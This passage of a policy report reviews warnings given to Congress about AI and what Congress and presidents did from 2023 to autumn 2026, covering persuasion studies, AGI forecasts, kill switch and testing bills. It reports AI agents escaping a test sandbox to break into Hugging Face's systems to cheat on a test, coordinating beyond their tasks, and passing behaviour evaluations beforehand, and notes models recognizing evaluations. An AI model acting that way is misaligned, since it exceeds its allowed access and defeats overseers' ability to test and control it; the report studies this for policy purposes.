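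These warnings will come true only if models can change people's political views and somebody uses them to do so on a scale large enough to matter. Experiments have now shown that models can change these views. In trials with American voters, a chatbot conversation of about six minutes about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

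*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

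The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly could not tell which claims were accurate, so "interactive disinformation" was a reasonable name for the danger.

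But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Marcus's idea of clandestine influence has had a more direct test. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) reported a field experiment with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot in ordinary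 use can't force anyone to sit through a political argument.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, including in elections, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. Covert persuasion is hard to detect, so this lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks that turning AI's persuasive ability into real influence may be difficult. One reason, according to *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), is that most people will continue to consume very little political news.

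Altman was right about what models would be able to do. He called the election a concern but never forecast that chatbots would swing it, so it would be unfair to count him as wrong even though nobody has shown that they did. Marcus predicted that outsiders would use AI to affect elections, but he gave no date, so no election can prove him wrong.

### General AI and automated researchers

Saunders testified that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years, which would be September 2027. The forecast is easier to check than most because Saunders gave OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though people will still argue about what counts as most work. If nobody has built AGI by then, the forecast won't really have failed, because Saunders claimed only that its arrival by that date was plausible.

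Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, expected human-level AI "within a few years to a couple of decades". He had previously thought it would take between a few decades and a century. He worried most about arrival within five years, by July 2028, because he thought scientists and regulators would probably need longer to prepare. Marcus had told the same subcommittee ten weeks earlier that AGI was not close and might take 50 years. Now that AI writes almost all the code at the leading companies, Marcus's estimate looks much less plausible than it did, though neither man has yet been proved right.

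The forecasts from the September 2026 hearing were narrower, covering only AI that does AI research. Liu reported Marius Hobbhahn's view that leading laboratories could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years, or by September 2028. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, was the only one of these witnesses to give a probability, putting the chance that companies would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 at "about 50%". That would mean AI systems doing all of the work, from choosing a question to acting on the results, without people steering them. Both forecasts are still open.

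Experts already disagree about whether a smaller milestone has been reached. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". The forecasting company FutureSearch gave only a 43% chance that this met a strict definition of the goal, mainly because the definition required the system to be autonomous. In October, FutureSearch also judged that Google DeepMind was well short of its own alert thresholds for AI that does machine-learning research. Experts will probably also disagree about whether an automated researcher has been built.

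Kokotajlo's estimate is close to some forecasts from people at AI companies. Lermen (2026) cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects a fully automated system by 2028. Company forecasts may be partly advertising, but Kokotajlo no longer works for a developer, and his number is not much lower. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* found empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation, but less understanding of how much automation would speed up AI progress or what risks it would bring.

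These estimates also change. Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that his group was revising its dates "in both directions". A lawmaker who relies on a figure from a hearing should check whether the witness still stands by it.

### A warning with no date

The warning closest to coming true had no firm date. Bengio asked in 2023 whether an AI with superhuman skills and internet access could break into other computers and copy itself to avoid a shutdown, and he thought loss of control might emerge in as little as a few years. Saunders listed autonomous cyberattacks among the catastrophic dangers of AGI.

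In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Liu, citing testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter, reported that about 1,200 of them had joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. According to Kokotajlo, the agents knew they were going beyond their assigned tasks, and they had earlier received reasonable-looking scores on tests of whether they behaved as their developers intended.

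This only partly fulfilled the prediction. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, whereas Bengio's main worry was an AI protecting its own existence, and the damage was far from catastrophic. But Saunders had associated such attacks with AGI, and these happened before experts agreed on whether AGI had arrived.

### Which warnings could a lawmaker use?

A warning helps a legislature most when it identifies the harm, gives some idea of when it might happen and includes a measure that would reduce it. Few of the warnings did all three.

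| Witness and warning | Date, threshold or probability | Position in December 2026 | Specific enough to act on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023: the industry causes "significant harm to the world" | None | Impossible to score | No |
| Altman, May 2023: chatbots manipulate voters | The 2024 election; no threshold | Ability shown, effect on the election not shown | Partly: he wanted people told when they are talking to AI |
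| Marcus, May 2023: outsiders use AI to affect elections | None | Impossible to disprove | No |
| Amodei, July 2023: AI fills the gaps in biological weapons work | Two to three years, without safeguards | Window closed; weak evidence against it for novices | Yes: required tests before release |
| Bengio, July 2023: human-level AI | A few years to a couple of decades | Open until the 2040s | Partly: the range is very wide |
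| Saunders, September 2024: AGI | As little as three years; no probability | Open until September 2027 | Partly: outside testing |
| Hobbhahn, September 2026: automated AI researchers | Two years; no probability | Open until September 2028 | Partly: evaluation throughout development |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026: automated AI research | About 50% by the end of 2028 | Open | Yes: less computing power for AI research |

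Amodei told senators that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, should oversee the tests, and warned that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested cutting the share to something like 10%. He also wanted much more openness about incidents, and complained that METR had investigated only one of several and had spent just six days on OpenAI's premises.

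Some of the best evidence did not depend on a forecast. Saunders was describing something he had seen when he said that hundreds of engineers could have stolen OpenAI's most advanced models, and a lawmaker could act on that without any view about when AGI would arrive.

### Why one outcome cannot score a rare event

Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Kokotajlo's 50% will score 0.25 whatever happens by the end of 2028. Clark's 60% will score 0.16 if he is right and 0.36 if he is wrong. We can learn little about either man's judgment from one result, and a fair grade would need dozens of their forecasts.

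The problem is much worse for catastrophes, which almost everyone expects to be rare. Suppose a witness thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, a skeptic thinks the chance is 0.1%, and ten quiet years follow. A quiet decade had a 90% chance by the witness's estimate and a 99% chance by the skeptic's, so the evidence favors the skeptic by only about 1.1 to 1. It would take roughly 250 quiet years to favor the skeptic by 10 to 1. A single catastrophe in the first year would favor the witness by 10 to 1, but any law passed in response would come too late to prevent it. Bengio made the same point to the subcommittee in 2023, when he urged it not to wait for a crisis before acting.

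A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If companies added safeguards because of Amodei's testimony, that testimony is partly why there has been no attack, and nobody can know what would have happened in those three years without it.

Legislators can learn more from events that happen often enough to be counted, such as break-ins by AI agents, failed safety tests and laboratory trials repeated with each generation of models. For biology, Hong and colleagues argue that policy should rest on continuous testing instead of a fixed judgment about current models. Hobbhahn described the recent incidents as "warning shots". But Kokotajlo told senators that models increasingly recognize when someone is evaluating them, and that good behavior in an evaluation will soon be almost no evidence of how they will behave in new situations.

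## What did Congress enact between 2023 and the summer of 2026?

Congress passed no law in this period imposing safety duties on developers of frontier models. It banned the publication of fake sexual images, added AI provisions to its annual defense and spending acts, and gave the government's AI testing center a small budget. Members introduced bills containing much of what the witnesses had asked for. One passed a committee unanimously in June 2026, but none had become law by early August.

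### What passed

Donald Trump signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), S. 146, on 19 May 2025, three weeks after Congress passed it. The act, now Public Law 119-12, makes it a crime in certain circumstances to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. The criminal part took effect at once, while websites and apps had a year to set up a process for requesting removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a request, and the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The act addresses a real harm but not frontier risk. Its duties fall on the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them, not on the company whose model made them.

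Congress also puts AI provisions into the annual defense authorization act. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted fewer than 30 AI laws enacted between 2017 and May 2025, nearly half of them provisions in defense or spending acts. Many concern the government's own research and use of AI. The defense act for fiscal 2023, for instance, required most agencies to keep a list of the ways they use it. None of the laws in that count, which includes the defense acts for fiscal 2024 and 2025, gave an agency broad authority over AI development. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI), still found no comprehensive federal AI law. The House passed the defense bill for fiscal 2027, H.R. 8800, on 22 July 2026, but the Senate had not yet acted on it in early August.

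The spending laws for fiscal 2026 came closest to addressing frontier risk. They allowed up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests leading models. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) also listed at least $55 million for the department's existing work on measuring AI, which Dario Amodei had asked Congress in 2023 to fund, and $30 million for a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power. The funding gives the center no power to require access to a model or delay its release.

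### What stalled

The most ambitious plan of 2023, a licensing framework that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published in September, never became a bill. In October, Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), a law firm's survey, counted three comprehensive AI frameworks in Congress and described some narrower legislation as likely to become law in the near future. In the next Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which would make developers take part in an Energy Department testing program. Hawley and Dick Durbin sponsored a separate liability bill, S. 2937. Neither bill includes the licensing agency proposed in the 2023 framework.

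Chuck Schumer's working group published its roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2024. The group wanted Congress to spend $32 billion a year on non-defense AI work as soon as possible, and it left the committees to write and pass individual bills. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, already had a bill to establish the AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) in law. The Senate Commerce Committee postponed its markup several times before approving that bill and another on auditing AI systems.

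Supporters then tried to attach several AI bills to legislation that Congress had to pass by the end of the year. Ted Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans refused, according to Axios. Cruz considered the bills an extension of Joe Biden's approach to regulation, although they had support from both parties and from industry. In committee he had proposed replacing the Cantwell-Young bill with a ten-year ban on Biden's AI order and anything similar, and no other senator supported him. That defeat did not matter, because the bills needed the cooperation of Republicans, who were about to take control of the Senate. Schumer said in December that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation that year, but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the election. The bills lapsed in January 2025.

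Much the same happened in the House, where the Science Committee approved nine AI bills on 11 September 2024, all by voice vote. One of them, H.R. 9497, would have set up a federal center to evaluate AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. Two weeks later, the committee approved a bill on voluntary reporting of AI incidents. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-sponsored it, promised to fight for floor time, as Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024) reported. Neither H.R. 9497 nor the incident-reporting bill became law.

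Obernolte also chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI, whose 24 members published a report in December 2024 with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The R Street Institute criticized the report for often being too general and leaving important details for later. Sixteen months after the report, Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), which combines more than 20 proposals from the task force. By August 2026 the bill had not moved beyond introduction.

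The proposal to establish the testing center in law got furthest. Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. It would authorize $20 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. The committee added a requirement that the center assess trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves, the subject of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast to the Senate three months later.

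Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, because the bill only authorizes spending. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported a larger sum but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. The bill had not reached the House floor by early August.

By then, bills existed for most of the witnesses' main requests. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) gives their status on 3 August.

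| Request in testimony | Bill | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers (Saunders, Toner) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, H.R. 3460 and S. 1792 | Introduced |
| Required testing of models (Amodei) | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Introduced |
| A kill switch (Russell) | AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Introduced |
| A license the government could revoke (Altman) | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which has a power to suspend models instead | Introduced |
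| Government money and expertise for measuring AI (Amodei, Toner) | AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | Approved by committee |

The FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, is the strongest of these. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year, and all frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents. The commerce secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on preliminary evidence, or for 90 days by a final order, after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day. The license Altman proposed in 2023 would have required a company to get permission first, whereas this bill would let it proceed until the government found a danger. The bill would also override some state laws, which made it contentious.

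Most of the bills that passed one chamber dealt with subjects other than catastrophic risk, such as AI training for small businesses and children's online safety. The closest to that subject was H.R. 1736, which the House passed in November 2025 and which would require yearly assessments of how terrorists might use generative AI. Even easy passage in one chamber did not guarantee enactment. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, by unanimous consent in 2024 and passed it again in January 2026, but it still had not become law.

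### How many AI bills were there?

The answer depends heavily on what counts as an AI bill. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted any bill containing the words "artificial intelligence". Members of Congress proposed 171 such bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, or 392 in the 118th Congress, and passed four in 2024. *List of AI bills before Congress* (2024), from the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, covered only major bills that expressly regulate or affect AI. It listed 41 for the two years to April 2024, even with unintroduced drafts included.

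Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*, from a site that tracks legislation, reported 145 AI bills introduced and one passed in the current 119th Congress by late February 2026. That is fewer than 392, but the difference doesn't necessarily show a loss of interest. The lower count covers about 14 months instead of 24, and the two counts may well use different definitions.

Counting laws by searching for a phrase can overstate the total, because the search picks up bills that mention AI only in passing, or understate it, because a defense act with many AI sections counts once at most. Stanford HAI warned that its figures might be too low for the second reason. Its 2025 edition listed 27 federal AI laws from 2016 to 2024. Its 2026 edition, which used a different dataset, listed only 25 from 2016 to 2025, even though the longer period included the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A count limited to laws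 that put safety duties on frontier developers would be zero for both Congresses. Stanford HAI's count of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, and was still 102 in 2025.

### What presidents did in the meantime

Joe Biden acted without Congress in October 2023 by signing Executive Order 14110, whose instructions to federal agencies included reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. He had no new law to support these requirements, so he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents certain powers over industry. Republicans objected at a March 2024 House hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". According to Just Security, the Virginia Democrat Gerry Connolly answered that when one branch of government fails to act, it creates a vacuum that almost demands action from the others.

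The Biden administration also created the AI Safety Institute, which relied on companies' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share their models with it, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirements. The institute became CAISI, with more emphasis on promoting innovation, and continued its voluntary testing. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the testing in May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes these tests as focused on cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons.

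By then the White House was more worried. Anthropic's decision in April to limit the release of its Mythos model had alarmed federal officials, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to such models. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. Trump delayed the order over concerns about regulation and signed a milder one on 2 June.

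Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a voluntary review in three steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered".
2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. (Some news reports described this as 30 days before public release, which could be later.)
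3. The developer and the government choose the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The order expressly rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing. Because the threshold depends on cyber ability, a model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would not be covered. CAISI's agreements include biology, but they are also voluntary.

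Agencies had 60 days to design the framework. In August the White House shared an outline with a handful of companies but did not publish the details, so outsiders could not judge whether the review was thorough. More than two dozen AI safety advocates from the left and the right called for the details to be released, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them, as LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

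### Why an order is easier to undo than a statute

A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without a vote in Congress, as Trump did with Biden's AI order less than 15 months after it was signed. Only Congress can repeal a statute, and it must pass another one to do so. If the AI bills of 2024 had become law, the obstacles that stopped them would now make them hard to repeal.

An order is also weaker than a law while it lasts, because a president can direct agencies only within the powers that the Constitution and existing laws provide, and cannot appropriate money or create new crimes. Trump's order of June 2026 depends on available funds and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. It does not require developers to share new models before release. The government can act much more forcefully where Congress has already given it the power. By July 2026 the Commerce Department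 had imposed export controls on one developer's models, and talks about restoring access followed, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Congress can overturn an executive order by passing a law, but it has rarely had the votes to pass AI legislation. Two bills against Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, H.R. 8031 and S. 3557, had not moved beyond introduction by August 2026.

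The companies and the testing center kept working together after Biden's order was revoked because both wanted to, and their cooperation still depends on that. H.R. 9363 would prevent a future administration from abolishing the center on its own, but a hostile Congress could still refuse to fund it, and the companies could still stop sharing their models.

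## What did Congress do when the warnings peaked in autumn 2026?

In September 2026, two months after AI agents broke into another company's computers, a researcher's warning about AI reached a far larger audience than any hearing had. Members of both parties called for action within days, and several already had bills, but none of those bills had become law by early December.

### The July breach

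In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and entered the systems that run Hugging Face's live service, looking for the answers to the test, according to Virtualization Review (2026), a trade publication. OpenAI had told the models to attempt complicated attacks within the test, but it hadn't told them to attack Hugging Face.

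Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. The models were a GPT model and an unreleased one, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and promised stronger protections around training and testing.

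Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The office also published a few of the messages the agents had sent one another, including "We should obey collective". A press release will pick the most alarming lines out of tens of thousands. The delay is more worrying than the messages, because OpenAI couldn't stop the breach before noticing it.

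That month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

The government had no law written for such cases, and an episode in June had shown how badly an older law fit them. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

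### The kill switch bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. They cited the breach as a reason for the bill, but the draft text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement.

A bill from Reps. Lieu and Moran would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a developer to use that ability. The government's response would have to match the severity of the incident. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the records, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce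 Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office. A company without a working switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million.

Lieu and Moran's bill would leave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the homeland security department, to decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. The agency could keep the definitions up to date, but developers wouldn't know whether they were covered until it had written them.

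A shutdown order could not have stopped the July breach while OpenAI was still unaware of it. The duty to report incidents and keep records might have been more useful because it would help the government and other companies learn from each failure.

Several AI safety groups praised the bill. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who had spoken at the House roundtable in April, argued that companies able to stop their agents would release products faster and win customers that their competitors couldn't. Lieu's office cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. Most people will agree that a dangerous machine should have an off switch, so the poll is weak evidence of whether they would accept the drawbacks. On 6 August, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill that year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI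 Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

### 8 September: the insiders' warning

OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. The same day, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, announced that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

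On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months there, giving up his equity. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither company was acting responsibly. The post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026).

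Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making it reliably do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

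Fortune counted this as at least the fifth notable resignation or group statement over safety at a frontier company since 2023. Hubinger's public support helped set it apart. Unlike the former employees who had testified to Congress, he and Marks could still lose their jobs, but they spoke on social media, where senators could not question them.

Coxon, Hubinger and Marks showed that some people close to the work were frightened, but they offered no new evidence about what the models could do. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) urged members of Congress to take the warnings seriously while admitting that nobody could validate them. It also reported critics' view that OpenAI and Anthropic were hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favor them over smaller rivals. This is a reasonable suspicion about a chief executive,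 but a poor explanation for Coxon's warning, since he had just given up his shares.

### The first week

The House was in recess when Coxon posted. On Wednesday 9 September, Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said Washington needed to wake up. On a television talk show, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). On Thursday, President Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction.

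Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by Friday dozens of members had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, and a handful were Republicans. Their proposals included Lieu's kill switch and Sanders's ban, and Ruben Gallego wanted a new committee on AI. Moran, who had co-sponsored the kill switch bill, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking".

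A senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who made extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a new AI committee, partly because its members could learn about AI so that other committees' staff wouldn't have to.

Even if the House had wanted to act, it had only four days of business left before a six-week recess that would last until after the election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centers and gave no sign of a broader effort on AI. Many Democrats were already talking about 2027. Joe Morelle of New York said AI should be a top priority for the next Congress, which his party hoped to control.

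Four days could be enough for the House to pass a bill that its leaders had chosen and almost nobody opposed. That month, it passed such a bill on data centers' electricity costs. House leaders had not chosen a frontier AI bill, and one would have faced more opposition.

### Johnson and Trump respond

Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, the heads of the main AI companies appeared to support regulation, but they disagreed about which bill Congress should pass. According to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026), OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in Cruz's committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical. The skeptics feared that the talks would leave the industry to police itself.

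The draft under discussion would have let Washington block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Only three months earlier, Sam Altman had urged Congress not to require federal approval before release. His company may now have favored these talks partly because the draft would override state laws, since he had complained for more than a year about having to comply with many different state rules.

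On Sunday, Johnson told CNN that he wanted a "partnership" with the companies, playing down his own role. He also said Congress should not "smother American innovation" with burdensome rules.

Trump went further on Monday, writing on Truth Social that the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity was "a HOAX". He compared it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He also wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, and that AI and data centers would be the greatest engine of economic development in history.

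The post began by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. Dick Durbin had been struck by the same thing at the first hearing in 2023. Trump treated it as a reason to dismiss the warning altogether, but if a company asks for rules that would hurt it, that is, if anything, weak evidence that it means what it says.

Trump's post also affected the likely vote count. A president who calls the danger a hoax might well veto a bill to address it, which gives Republican members little reason to take a difficult vote.

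### The Hawley-Blumenthal letter

By Tuesday 15 September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders demanding a vote on S. 2938, their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They argued that the attacks by AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", Solender reported.

Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 2938*, 2025). In June 2026, the bill tracker Legisletter still listed that referral as the latest action (*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*).

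Its evaluation program would work as follows, according to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025):

1. The Energy Department sets up the program within 90 days of the law's enactment.
2. Developers of advanced AI systems must take part. On request, they hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.
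3. The department offers classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to get past a model's safeguards. It gives each developer a formal report on the risks it finds.
4. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary sends Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, then updates it at least once a year.
5. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

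A developer that refused to take part could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if the model did badly on the department's tests. In 2023, Dario Amodei had asked Congress for a stronger rule that would stop developers from releasing a model until it passed.

This makes S. 2938 mainly a way for the government to collect evidence, as its sponsors say in the statement of purposes. The testers would report on whether models can copy themselves, deceive their operators or do AI research. The energy secretary would also have to propose options in case superintelligence seemed likely, "including potential nationalization", which is unusual language for a Republican senator's bill.

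The ban on release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach either. The bill defines deployment as giving people outside the company access to a system, and OpenAI was running its agents internally. The duty to take part also covers companies that have only begun to train an advanced system, so government testers might have examined the models earlier.

On Monday, Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said they were founding a caucus for small AI businesses that would also work on a federal framework. John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had asked the 2023 witnesses for reforms in plain English, planned to introduce a kill switch bill of his own on Wednesday 16 September. Senators said none of the bills was moving (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Sanders held his private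 briefing for senators that Wednesday.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. It would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders's office had described the main terms three weeks earlier. The bill would permanently ban the development and release of superintelligence, and pause all advanced AI development until the new regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. The regulator would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

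The sponsors wanted the United States to seek agreements that would ban superintelligence everywhere. This partly answers the usual objection that an American ban would give China the lead. But agreements would take time, and the bill would stop American companies immediately.

They also relied on the companies' promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each said in some form that they would halt development, or at least delay new models, if their technology advanced faster than their ability to make it safe. Sanders's office argued that none had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises.

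The definition of superintelligence may be the bill's weakest part. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but this definition would include AI that is only as good as people at many things. Some existing models might already qualify, and OpenAI's lawyers would have trouble explaining Brockman's remark about Astra. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It is much closer to what the sponsors fear, but a regulator would find it very hard to test for safely.

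The bill had almost no chance of passing in a Republican Congress. But a senator had now proposed prison sentences for building a kind of AI that several companies were openly trying to build, while the strictest common proposal in 2023 had been to require a license.

### The Senate's last week

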